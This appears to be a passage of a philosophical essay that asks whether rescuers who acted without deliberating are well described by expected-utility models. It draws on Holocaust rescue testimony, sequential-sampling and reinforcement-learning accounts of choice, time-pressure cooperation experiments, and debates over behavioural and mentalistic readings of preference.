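Letting him in may have taken a few seconds, but hiding people for years takes planning. Jazwinski and Hill describe how Corrie ten Boom hid Jews in her family's house in the Netherlands. She had a secret space built behind a false wall in her bedroom, with an outside vent and a store of water, hardtack and vitamins. An alarm gave the people in the house time to reach it. She also cycled around the area to collect ration cards and carry warnings.

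Ten Boom had to think about *how* to hide people, but she could do this without reopening the question of *whether* to hide them. An expected-utility model suits the question of how. Someone choosing between a cellar and a false wall can compare the chances that a search party will find each. We can't infer from that comparison whether she ever compared helping with refusing.

The commitment to help may not have been sudden either. Before arranging for the hiding place, ten Boom offered herself in prayer for the Jews, "In any way. Any place. Any time." She committed herself before she knew the details, but she did so consciously, and the words of the prayer don't show whether she had thought about refusing. Kowalyk had watched the Germans mistreat forced labourers day after day before Berger knocked, and she may have decided what she would do long before anyone asked her.

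Some rescuers committed themselves in stages. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* describes an "upward curve of risk" that might begin with smuggling food into a ghetto, continue with bringing someone out, and end with sheltering that person for several years. A model with only two options for such a rescuer, "shelter him for three years" and "refuse", represents a choice she never faced in that form. A more accurate model would have a choice at each stage, and she might have deliberated at some stages and not at others.

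### Three ways of having no choice

"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Kowalyk could have shut the door. She might mean that shutting it never came to mind, that it came to mind but was unthinkable, or that she considered it and rejected it.

Suppose first that shutting the door never occurred to Kowalyk. Marty's statement about the flood is easiest to read this way. Kowalyk was then aware of only one option, so a defender of a mentalistic expected-utility model has to say that an unnoticed process compared the two options. A behavioural interpretation does not have this problem, because the modeller, not Kowalyk, puts "shut the door" on the list of options.

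If a rescuer considered shutting the door and decided against it, even a mentalistic model can fit her decision. "I had no choice" then means that the alternative was much worse, as when someone hands her wallet to a robber. Monroe's remark that rescuers would have found it hard to live with themselves can be read this way.

Two philosophers have examined the remaining possibility, that the alternative was unthinkable. Bernard Williams called it practical necessity. For Williams, "ought" stands to "must" as "best" stands to "only", so a person who concludes "I must do this" has gone beyond concluding that it would be best. He thinks that a person can reach such a conclusion by deliberating, and that she then discovers something about her own character, that she cannot do the alternative. She is still physically able to do it, since the door would shut if she tried to shut it.

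Harry Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" for cases where a person cannot bring herself to will the alternative and does not want to be able to. The second condition distinguishes her from an addict, who may wish he could stop. His example is a mother who decides after careful thought to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she cannot do it. Volitional necessity can therefore override a conclusion reached by deliberation, while practical necessity can itself be such a conclusion. Because neither requires that the person acted without thinking, a rescuer's "I had no choice" is by itself poor evidence for premise (2).

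Necessity can still conflict with an expected-utility model in another way. Let the utility be 1 if Berger survives and nobody finds him, 0 if the Germans find him and kill everyone in the house, and t if Kowalyk turns him away. If the risk of discovery is r, letting him in has expected utility

(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0 = 1 − r

so the formula ranks letting him in first when t is below 1 − r. If t is 0.6, she should let him in when the risk is 0.3 and turn him away when it is 0.5.

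Now suppose that turning him away is unthinkable, so that she would let him in at any risk short of certainty. The model can fit this by setting t at 0 or below, which means that she finds turning him away at least as bad as the death of everyone in the house. But she may think it would be worse for everyone, including Berger, to die than for her to send him away. In that case t must be above 0, and there must be some risk below 1, perhaps very close to it, at which shutting the door has the higher expected utility. If she would still open it, no value of t fits, and her preferences violate the continuity axiom. This conflict arises even on a behavioural interpretation, because it concerns what she would do and not how she thinks.

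A modeller could avoid the conflict by removing "turn him away" from the list of options. That leaves one option, which ranks first whatever its expected utility, so the modeller has assumed the necessity that the model was supposed to explain.

Probably few rescuers had preferences this extreme. Interviewers ask people why they helped, not at what risk they would have refused. In Kroneberg's analysis, people who perceived a greater risk were less likely to help even when someone asked them, although the effect was weaker among those with the strongest concern for others. In the group that saw the greatest risk, 26 decisions, about 19% of the total, were refusals. A rescuer can sincerely say that refusing was unthinkable in her situation, even if she would have refused at a greater risk.

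### The people who did not act

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who helped. Rand and Epstein compared their medallists with people describing unrelated decisions, not with people who were at the same fires and floods but didn't help. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* compares 27 Carnegie rescuers with other groups of altruists and controls, but it examines their traits and preferences, not their thoughts during an emergency.

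Bystanders may not have deliberated either. By her account, the idea of helping her cousin never came up for the Dutch woman with the hiding place, so she did not weigh his life against her own safety. A passenger who freezes on the subway platform, or assumes that the staff will deal with the emergency, may also later report that he didn't think.

This is compatible with premise (2), which is about rescuers and could be true of bystanders as well. But it means that the absence of weighing can't make a rescuer's act admirable or explain why she acted when others didn't. The difference would have to lie in what each of them noticed and cared about.

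The language of necessity can also describe refusing to help. The Oliners' interviewers asked people whether they had ever received a request for help during the war that they *had to* refuse, and thirty-eight of those who had helped Jews said yes. The same person could help on one occasion and feel that she had no choice but to refuse on another.

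## Whether fast moral choices hide a comparison

A rescuer who honestly reports that she weighed nothing may still have compared her options without noticing, and premise (2) would then be false of her. Psychologists and neuroscientists have described two processes that could produce a moral choice quickly and without deliberation. In the first, the brain compares two options by adding up evidence about which is better until one is far enough ahead. In the second, it relies on a value that past experience has attached to a type of act, such as helping someone up, which need not involve a comparison.

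### Adding up evidence

A sequential-sampling model represents a choice between two options as a running total. At each step, the brain adds a noisy estimate of how much better one option is than the other. The person chooses one option when the total reaches an upper threshold, and the other when it reaches a lower threshold.

Suppose the bystander values jumping above staying by 0.5 per step, and the thresholds are 2 and −2. Noise adds 0.8 at the first step, subtracts 1.1 at the second, and adds 0.2 and 0.4 at the next two. The running total is 1.3, 0.7, 1.4, and then 2.3, so she jumps at the fourth step. If the difference in value were 2 per step, she would jump at the first step with the same noise. If it were only 0.1, the total would be 0.7 after four steps and she would still be undecided.

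A one-sided comparison is therefore quick. A bystander who cares far more about the man's life than about the danger to herself would reach the threshold almost at once, and she might not notice that she had compared anything.

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, tested a model of this kind on choices about money. Each of 51 men made 180 choices in a brain scanner, and these choices affected an anonymous partner in another room. By default, each person would get $50. Every proposal gave one of them more than $50 and the other less, and the participant had four seconds to accept or reject it. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and paid out its result.

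In their model, the running total T changes like this:

T(t) = T(t − 1) + w_self × (S − 50) + w_other × (O − 50) + noise

S and O are the dollar amounts proposed for the man and his partner, and the weights measure how much he values a dollar for each of them. He accepts the proposal if T reaches the upper threshold and rejects it if T reaches the lower one. The thresholds can move towards zero over time, so that he eventually decides even when the choice is close.

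On average, w_self was 0.006 and w_other was 0.001, so a dollar for himself counted about six times as much as a dollar for his partner. With these weights, a proposal of $20 for himself and $60 for his partner changes the total by 0.006 × (−30) + 0.001 × 10 = −0.17 at each step, apart from noise, and he soon rejects it. A proposal of $40 and $100 changes it by only 0.006 × (−10) + 0.001 × 50 = −0.01. He will probably take longer to decide on it, and noise could easily lead him to accept it.

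Hutcherson and colleagues estimated each man's weights and thresholds from a random half of his choices, then used them to predict the other half. The predictions correlated at 0.94 with how much each man gave on average and at 0.96 with how long he took. Within each man, across the nine types of proposal, the correlation averaged 0.88 for choices and 0.53 for response times. Predicting response times as well as choices is stronger evidence of a real process than fitting choices alone, because someone's choices don't constrain how long each should take. However, the model predicted choices less well when accepting meant giving up money, which is the case most like a rescue. It did better when the weights could vary depending on which of the two men would end up with more money.

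The scans fit the model too. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with the money offered to the man himself, activity in the right temporoparietal junction rose with the money offered to his partner, and activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with both. We would expect this pattern if the brain valued the two payoffs separately and then combined them, although a correlation can't show that the choice depended on these signals.

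### Slow generosity and mistaken generosity

The men made the generous choice in 21% of trials, and generous choices took longer than selfish ones, averaging 2.30 seconds against 2.13. The model produces the same delay with one process and the same settings on every trial, so the delay alone does not show that the men had to override a selfish impulse to be generous. When a man gives more weight to his own money, the generous option is rarely far ahead, so the total takes longer to reach the threshold for it. The model also implies that the delay should shrink in more generous men, and it did.

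Some of the generosity may have been accidental. If the weights are held fixed, moving the thresholds closer to zero makes choices faster and mistakes more common. When someone favours himself, his mistakes tend to be generous. By the fitted weights, about 49% of the generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10% of the selfish ones. These figures depend on the model being right about what each man preferred, so the experimenters also looked for signs of regret. They had warned the men that a computer would reverse 40% of their choices at random. A brain region that responds to good outcomes responded more strongly when the computer reversed a generous choice than a selfish one, as if the man were relieved.

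These results are evidence that the men compared their options, but not that they calculated expected utilities. They had no probabilities to weigh, since the chance of a reversal was the same whatever they chose. Because of the noise, a man with stable values will also sometimes choose the option he values less. An expected-utility model that allows no errors would misdescribe him, even though he does compare his options.

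The same approach works beyond gifts of money between students. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that one type of sequential-sampling model fit both moral choices and choices about what people saw well. In both cases, the total moved more slowly when the evidence for the two options was more evenly matched. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* adds a weight for fairness and estimates the weights separately for recipients who differ in need and merit. A model like that could represent a bystander for whom seeing someone in desperate need changes how much that person's welfare counts, but it would still represent her as comparing options.

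### Values stored from past results

A person can also act without forecasting what will happen, by relying on how similar acts turned out before. In the simplest theory of such learning, each type of act has a stored value, which changes after every result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. Suppose α is 0.5 and a girl starts with no view about helping people who have fallen. The first three people she helps are grateful, and each counts as a result of 1. The fourth ignores her, which counts as 0.

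| Occasion | Old value | Result | Result minus old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Fourth | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

With a smaller α, one snub would change the value less, and the value would settle close to the average result. If helping goes well nine times in ten, that average is 0.9, which is also the expected utility of jumping in the subway example. But the girl learns this value without listing outcomes or multiplying by probabilities, and she can use the stored value when she next sees someone fall.

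The two quantities diverge when circumstances change. If the train is so close that the chance of success is only 0.2, the expected utility of jumping drops to 0.2 at once, while the stored value stays near 0.9 until she gets some bad results. Psychologists use the same contrast to test for habits in rats. After long training, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, which it would not do if it were forecasting the outcome of each press.

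In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman (*Action, Outcome, and Value*) and Molly Crockett (*Models of Morality*) independently applied this distinction to morality. Both contrast a process that chooses acts by forecasting their outcomes with one that relies on values learned for the acts themselves. They use this contrast to explain why most people would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Forecasting the outcomes favours pushing, because five people would live and one would die. But pushing people has led to tears and punishment since childhood, so the act has a low learned value, even in the rare case where it would save lives.

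Cushman had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment, in which he and his colleagues asked people to simulate violence, such as hitting a false leg with a hammer. The participants knew they were hurting nobody, yet they showed stronger physical signs of stress than when they watched someone else do it. The act itself seems to have disturbed them, since they expected no bad outcome.

These examples concern an aversion to harming people, whereas a rescue would need a strong positive value for helping them. The learning rule can produce either equally well, but people's reluctance to push someone is not evidence that they would go onto a subway track because of a stored value. The bystander has also probably never pulled anyone off a track, so she would have to apply a value learned in milder cases.

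Crockett also describes a process in which a stimulus directly triggers approach or withdrawal, regardless of what the person has learned about the results of the act. A child's scream might draw an adult towards it in this way. If this process alone produced the adult's movement, the movement would be close to a reflex and would not count as non-deliberative action in the sense that matters for premise (2).

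An agent that relies on stored values may still compare acts. In most computer models of this kind of learning, the agent has a stored value for every act open to it and tends to take the act with the highest value. A bystander who worked this way would compare jumping with pressing the alarm, but would not forecast what either would lead to. However, the sight of the man on the track might bring only one act to mind, and she might do it because its stored value reaches a fixed level. In that case she would not be comparing it with any other act.

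### Giving people ten seconds

Making people choose quickly may show what they do when they cannot weigh their options. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tried this in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). They proposed that many people learn from daily life that cooperating benefits them, so it becomes their first response. If so, deliberation should make people more selfish in an anonymous, one-time game, because they can see that they would earn more by not cooperating. Evolutionary models have since made this account of learned cooperation more precise.

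They tested the idea with a public goods game. Each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally, so a player gets back only one cent for every two she puts in. If everyone puts in everything, each earns $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the other three give all of theirs, she earns $10 and they earn $6 each. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long.

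In one of these experiments, hurried students gave 15.31 percentage points more of their money than delayed students. But that figure leaves out everyone who broke the time limit, and in the 2012 experiments about half of the hurried players did. With everyone included, the difference falls to 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.84 to 19.00), so chance could explain it.

In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Rand helped design the protocol, and each laboratory registered its plans in advance. The table gives their results and those of Rand's 2016 meta-analysis. A positive number means hurried players gave more.

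| Source | Everyone included | Only people who kept to the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 points | 15.31 points |
| Bouwmeester and colleagues | −0.37 points | 10.37 points |
| Rand's meta-analysis, time-pressure studies | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |

In the replication, 65.9% of the hurried players missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the delayed players answered too soon. Excluding these players can make the deadline appear to raise giving when it has no effect. Suppose half of all players are quick and give 80% of their money, the other half are slow and give 40%, and the deadline doesn't change what anyone gives. The hurried and delayed groups both average 60%. If the experimenters drop the slow players from the hurried group for missing the deadline, that group's average rises to 80%, while the delayed group's stays at 60%.

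This worry is realistic, because other studies have found that people who answer quickly tend to give more. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that this selection is the most straightforward explanation for their 10.37-point result, and they found no evidence that hurrying people makes them more cooperative.

Including everyone avoids the selection problem, but it can hide a real effect if most people ignore the deadline. The confidence interval for the average effect of −0.37 points runs up to 1.86. If the deadline affected only the 34.1% who met it, that upper limit would mean an effect of about 5.5 points on them, so a modest effect is still possible. But the instructions clearly hurried people. In all but one laboratory, the hurried players took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and the delayed players between 22 and 34, yet the two groups gave almost the same amounts.

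Rand's meta-analysis covered 51 studies and 15,850 people, and included other ways of making people rely on intuition. It found a positive effect in games where keeping the money always pays more, but the results varied widely between studies. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues later pooled 82 experiments in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020). They found a smaller overall effect, which disappeared when they left out six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion.

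Even a large and reliable effect would have been weak evidence about premise (2). Ten seconds is more than enough for a comparison. The men in the scanner took just over two seconds per choice. By the model's estimate, reading the offer and responding took almost 0.9 seconds of that, which left little more than a second for comparing. A deadline could also make people more generous just by lowering their thresholds, so that they still compared the options, but less carefully and with more mistakes.

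The weak results don't count against the rescuers' reports either. A player who reads that contributions are doubled and the pot is divided has to work out what cooperating would cost her, whereas someone who sees a man fall in front of a train knows at once that he needs help.

### Why speed does not identify the process

Much of moral psychology has used response time to separate intuition from deliberation. In *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, Kahane (2014) describes a well-known early report by Greene and his colleagues that people took longer to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge than to disapprove of them. This suggested that approval needed deliberation, but the difference did not hold up when researchers used better examples. A competing mental task, another common test for deliberation, slowed people's approval in such cases but didn't make them approve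 less often.

Kahane also points out that these studies mixed up what people judged with how obvious the judgement was to them. Pushing the man produces the better outcome, but most people find it intuitively wrong. If approving of it takes extra thought, that may be because approval goes against an intuition, rather than because it takes longer to work out which act saves more lives. By contrast, most people see immediately that they should lie to prevent a murder, though Kant claimed they must not, and lying also produces the better outcome.

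A quick choice may show only that one answer was obvious to the person choosing. The bystander may have jumped quickly because they compared the options and jumping seemed far better, because helping had a high stored value, or because jumping was the only option that came to mind. These explanations differ on what the bystander would have done in another situation.

| What made her jump | Did she compare jumping with another act? | If she sees that success is less likely | If she notices an emergency stop within reach |
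|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that jumping was better than staying | Yes | She becomes less likely to jump | She may press it if that looks better |
| Jumping had the highest stored value | Yes | No immediate change | She presses it if it has a higher stored value |
| Jumping alone came to mind, and its stored value was high enough | No | No immediate change | She still jumps, unless the stop calls up its own response first |

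Nobody can run this experiment on a subway platform, but Kroneberg's data on people who hid Jews are a rough substitute. When someone they trusted asked them to help, money and space made no detectable difference, which fits a triggered response. But perceived risk did have an effect, which suggests that at least some people were comparing options. People asked for shelter also have more time to think than someone who sees a train coming.

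### From the scanner to the platform

A defender of expected-utility models could argue that if the brain compares options in choices about money, in moral choices and in judgements about what people see, it probably does so in rescues too. This would explain all these cases simply, and also why people don't notice the comparison. But the experiments behind this argument all gave people the options. The men in the scanner saw a proposal, knew the default and were told to choose whichever they preferred, which they could hardly have done without some sort of comparison. Nobody gives the bystander a set of options, and she may think of only one thing to do, as experienced firefighters often say they do at a fire.

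The men also faced the same kind of choice 180 times, whereas most rescuers respond to only one emergency. With that much repetition, the men could easily have developed a routine of comparing payoffs.

The stakes were also limited, since the most a man in the scanner could do for his partner was give him some extra money. Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that this may be why they saw no response in the anterior insula, a region that other studies link to witnessing pain. Their task probably involved a fairly abstract view of costs and benefits, so it may have missed processes that seeing someone suffer would trigger.

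The 51 men are also a poor match for rescuers. They were healthy volunteers from a university community, 22 years old on average, who usually kept the money. People who have risked their lives for strangers might weigh the same things very differently, or not weigh them at all, and we can't learn which from how these men divided money.

A sequential-sampling model could predict perfectly how quickly people start a rescue without showing that they compare options. Its running total might represent the difference between jumping and staying, or it might measure only how clearly the man on the track needs help. In either case, the bystander would jump when the total reached a threshold, and she would jump sooner the clearer his danger was. We could distinguish the two only by finding out whether the total also depended on the benefits of staying.

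A defender might reply that the threshold itself represents the option of staying, because someone with more to lose will need more evidence before she moves. That depends on when the threshold was set. If temperament and upbringing fixed it years ago, the danger on this platform doesn't affect it, and she is not weighing that danger now. But if the threshold rises when she sees how close the train is, she is weighing the danger to herself against the man's need, even if staying on the platform never crossed her mind. Premise (2) denies that she weighs them.

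## Representing the choice without describing the thought

An expected-utility model might describe only what the bystander chose and leave open how she came to choose it. Economists have defended their models in this way since the 1940s. If they are right, premise (1), which says that these models represent an act as the result of comparing options, is false, and it may not matter whether she weighed the danger against the man's need.

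### The billiard player

In 1948, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, measures the angles by eye and instantly calculates the best shot. He does none of this and may know no geometry, but the method works because he plays as if he did. Friedman and Savage treated expected utility in the same way. Their hypothesis was that people choose as if they knew the odds and had compared expected utilities, and they thought it a good hypothesis if it predicted people's choices.

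On this "as if" reading, premise (1) is false. A model that ranks jumping above staying does not imply that the bystander compared the two, just as the formulas don't imply that the player did trigonometry.

But the analogy is weaker than it looks. We know what the billiard player is trying to do, and physics determines which shots will do it, so his next shot could prove the modeller wrong. We don't know in advance how bad it would be for the bystander to watch the man die, so the modeller has to infer that value, x, from what she does. The player has also practised for years, and he would not be an expert if he usually missed, so we have reason to expect him to play as if he had calculated. Most rescuers act only once, so we need some other reason to expect the same of them.

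### Two readings of a preference

The "as if" reading belongs to the behavioural interpretation, on which preferring one option to another means, roughly, choosing it or being disposed to choose it when both are available. On a mentalistic interpretation, a preference is a state of mind that can cause a choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for example, takes it to be a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered. Premise (1) is much closer to the truth on this interpretation, although the bystander might have made that judgement long before she reached the platform.

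In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behavioural view called "mindless economics", which holds that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject both claims. They argue that better instruments and experiments have given other sciences new kinds of evidence, so economists have no reason to rule out what people report or what brain scans show. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Physicists see only the traces of electrons, but believe in electrons because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences for the same reason.

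If they are right, interviews with rescuers and measurements of response times could count against a model of a rescuer even if it predicts her choices perfectly. Gul and Pesendorfer's view rules out using such evidence against the model.

In *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, Moscati (2021) objects that Dietrich and List make everything in a decision theory real by fiat. Their argument also assumes that there is one best theory, but some psychologists and economists explain choices by simple rules instead of preferences. A rescuer might follow the rule "if someone is drowning and you can swim, go in". If we took such a theory at face value, we would conclude that her mind contains the rule and no preference.

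Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but that we need the behavioural one when we use the theory to say how people should choose. If he is right, premise (1) is a problem for someone describing the rescuer and less of a problem for someone asking whether she acted rationally.

### The sleepy coffee drinker

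In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that even those who want to explain actions by beliefs and desires should interpret decision-theoretic models behaviourally.

Thoma's main example begins with her drinking coffee one morning and tea on another, though both are available each time. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the day she drank tea. Both explanations refer to attitudes to things described in very general terms, such as tasting coffee or being calm. Thoma calls these attitudes coarse-grained.

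Suppose the flatmate now builds a model with two outcomes, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea". Her choices fit a single ranking only if she is indifferent between the two. But he knows she isn't indifferent, because on either day she would have looked for the drink she chose if he had misplaced it. So he needs more detailed outcomes that include whether she has a meeting, whether she is late, how good the coffee is and whether she is using the last tea bag. In general, the outcomes must include everything that could affect her choice in the situations he wants to model. Preferences over such outcomes are fine-grained.

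Thoma's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Useful decision-theoretic models contain preferences between fine-grained outcomes.
2. So, on a mentalistic interpretation, they apply only to people who have attitudes to fine-grained outcomes.
3. People often choose intentionally, for a reason and rationally without having such attitudes.
4. Their choices can still be consistent enough for a model to fit.
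5. So a behavioural interpretation covers these people and a mentalistic one does not.

To support (3), she describes a woman who makes coffee while half asleep, thinking of little except how good it will taste. The woman would not make coffee if she had an important meeting. But she has never formed an attitude to "drinking coffee on a day when I have no meeting, am not running late, and so on". She just wants coffee, and nothing stops her from making it.

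A mentalist might reply that the woman's choices could not be so consistent unless she weighed all these factors, and that this weighing produces the fine-grained attitude. Thoma answers that people can learn or evolve ways of avoiding inconsistent choices without conscious weighing. For example, the woman's impulse to make coffee might be blocked on the day of a meeting. Thoma allows that this could be called unconscious weighing, but the weighing could lead straight to a choice, and a fine-grained attitude between the two would explain nothing further.

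A mentalist might also say that a rational person needs an overall attitude because she has to do what serves her desires best on balance. Thoma agrees that she has to do this but denies that she needs an overall attitude to do it. If the woman's desire for coffee outweighs her concern for her health, drinking it serves her desires best whether or not she has formed a view about the whole outcome. Forming such a view also takes time, and there is evidence that people are often more satisfied with decisions they made without weighing reasons.

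The mentalist's last argument is that preferences must be mental states to explain choices. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another and says that she did it "because I preferred it". Her answer tells us almost nothing, because we want to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or would help her win a game. The desires that would tell us this are coarse-grained, and we can infer them from a pattern of choices whether or not we interpret preferences as mental states.

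### From the kitchen to the platform

The same argument applies to the bystander. Her desire to get the man out of the way of the train is coarse-grained. But she would not have jumped if she had been holding her two-year-old's hand, so a model that covers both cases must include the child in its outcomes. She probably had no attitude to "saving a man on a day when my child is with his grandmother". If Thoma is right, only a behavioural model can represent her choices, and premise (1) is false of that model.

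In 1973, the economist Amartya Sen told an audience that they had probably not chosen their seats by calculating the pros and cons of every vacant chair. He thought such choices counted against the behavioural interpretation, under which they had preferences between chairs they had never compared. Thoma thinks such choices count in its favour, because a theory that left them out would be much less useful.

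The bystander is harder to model than the coffee drinker, who chooses every morning and soon produces a pattern. The bystander jumps once, so nearly all the preferences in her model are claims about what she would do in situations that never arise. If those claims are true, presumably something lasting about her makes them true, such as what she cares about and what she tends to notice. A behavioural model doesn't describe these things, but whether its predictions are right depends on them.

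The behavioural interpretation also has trouble with a bystander who wants to jump but is too frightened to move. Since he stays on the platform, the model represents him as preferring to stay, just as it would a bystander who doesn't care whether the man lives. Thoma points out that if someone acts against his preferences, those preferences would not explain his act anyway. But they would explain other things about him, such as why he is ashamed afterwards.

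In a related paper, Thoma defends leaving the psychology of choice in a "black box". Moscati agrees that this has benefits but objects that she doesn't discuss its drawbacks. The drawbacks may be small for a study of how the price of coffee affects sales, but someone who wants to know why the bystander jumped is asking about the psychology that this approach leaves out.

Thoma's argument does not support premise (2). She allows that people without fine-grained attitudes may still weigh considerations unconsciously. If the bystander did so, premise (2) would be false of her even though she had no preference in the mentalist's sense.

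### Different minds behind the same choices

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, a representation theorem lets us describe her choices with probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that these need not be her real beliefs and desires. They point out that we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, even though it is a machine.

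They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and he believes a certain plan would do it. But the blow leaves his preferences unchanged, so he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Such a case may be psychologically impossible, but that would be because a law of psychology connects preferences to beliefs and desires, and the theorem doesn't supply that law.

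The theorems don't even show that his degrees of belief must be probabilities. Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through Zynda's example, which replaces each probability p with a strength of belief b = 9p + 1. An option is then ranked by subtracting 1 from each b, multiplying by the utility of the outcome, and adding up the results.

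In the subway example, the bystander then believes to degree 9.1 that there is enough time and to degree 1.9 that there isn't. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so they are not probabilities even after rescaling. Jumping scores 8.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.1, and staying scores 8.1x + 0.9x = 9x. She should jump when x is below 0.9, as before.

A different method keeps the usual formula but lets the utility of an outcome depend on the state of the world. It gives the same choices to two people who clearly don't think alike, whereas the previous method could be just another notation for the same beliefs. The first bystander in the table is confident that she has time to save the man and would rather die than watch him die. The second thinks her chances of having time are even, but would find it much worse to watch him die if she could have saved him.

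| | Confident bystander | Doubtful bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of enough time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Utility if both live | 1 | 1.8 |
| Utility if both die | 0 | 0 |
| Utility if she watches him die and there was time | −1 | −1.8 |
| Utility if she watches him die and there was no time | −1 | −0.2 |
| Expected utility of jumping | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of staying | −1 | −1 |

If the second bystander's other utilities depend on the state in the same way, the two bystanders will agree about every act whose outcome depends on how much time there is. On a behavioural interpretation, there is no real difference between them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a realist view on which Zynda's numbers are only another way of writing the usual ones, while state-dependent utilities like these represent a different psychology. A mentalist who holds such a view needs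 evidence besides choices to tell which bystander jumped. For example, we could ask her how likely she thought she was to reach him in time.

### A utility function for every act

A model that need not describe how the bystander thinks is very easy to build. If the modeller assigns a utility of 1 to jumping and 0 to everything else, the bystander maximised expected utility by jumping. If she had stayed, the modeller could have assigned the 1 to staying. The same method works for a man who pushes someone onto the track and for a stone that rolls onto it.

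We learn nothing about her from a model that would have fitted whatever she did. So a defender who rejects premise (1) by adopting the behavioural interpretation needs to show that the model could have been wrong.

It could be wrong if the same utilities had to fit several choices. Suppose we could find out what the bystander would do at different odds. She would jump if the chance of success were 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, but not 0.6. With more questions, we find that she switches at 0.65. At that point the two options are equally good, so x is 0.65.

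The modeller can now use this x to predict a choice that played no part in finding it. Suppose the platform has an emergency stop. Pressing it is safe and stops the train in time with probability q. If it fails, she has to watch the man die. Pressing it therefore has expected utility

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.65

and jumping still has an expected utility of 0.9 if its chance of success is 0.9. The stop is better whenever q is above 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. If she knows that the stop works 95% of the time and would still jump, the model is wrong about her, at least with its outcomes as they stand.

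The stakes offer another test. Suppose she has a small child at home, and the utility of both people dying falls from 0 to −0.5. Jumping is now better than staying only if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) > 0.65

which requires p to be above about 0.77. The exact figure depends on the −0.5, which the modeller would have to estimate from other choices. But if dying has become worse for her and nothing else has changed, she should need better odds than before. If she would accept worse odds, the model has failed.

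These tests are much less useful for someone who would jump whatever the odds, because any x below 0 fits her choices and only the emergency stop would be informative. But perceived risk affected the choices in Kroneberg's data, so it seems a model could make definite predictions about at least some potential rescuers.

Passing the tests would make the model more informative but premise (2) harder to defend. If the bystander's choice depends on how likely she is to die and on what she would lose, she seems to weigh those things against the man's life. But when the train is very close, she may not see the man as someone she could reach, so the impulse to jump never arises. Or the thought of her child may block the impulse, as an important meeting blocks the coffee drinker's. If we count either process as unconscious weighing, premise (2) is false of her. Otherwise it may be true, but an expected-utility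 model still describes her choices correctly.

### How much to give up for person number 100

Researchers can't vary the odds of a real rescue, but they can check whether people who have made great sacrifices for others also choose differently in other situations. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports such a test. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their closest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely knew at number 100. They then made a series of choices about people at seven points on the list. In one, they could keep $155, or keep $75 and have person number 10 get $75 too. Most people give up less money as the other person becomes more distant, which psychologists call social discounting.

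The experimenters described this pattern with the formula

v = V / (1 + k × N)

where N is the other person's place on the list, v is the amount the participant would give up for them, V is the amount without any discounting, and k is the discount rate. If V is $80 and k is 0.04, someone would give up 80/5 = $16 for person number 100. If k is only 0.01, she would give up 80/2 = $40.

The table compares each group's discount rate with that of 58 ordinary adults, after adjusting for age and sex. The ratios follow from the reported differences in the logarithm of k. A ratio below 1 means the group discounted less.

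| Group | People | Discount rate relative to ordinary adults | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 11 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Kidney donors who gave to a stranger | 58 | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.65 |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 41 | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Kidney donors who gave to a specific person | 57 | 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| Heroic rescuers | 14 | 0.49 | 0.11 to 2.09 |
| Bone marrow or stem cell donors | 36 | 0.53 | 0.20 to 1.41 |

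For four of the groups, this consistency gives a utility model some content. A modeller who explained a kidney donation by the high value the donor places on strangers' welfare would also predict that she gives up more money for person number 100. That prediction was correct, though it could have been wrong.

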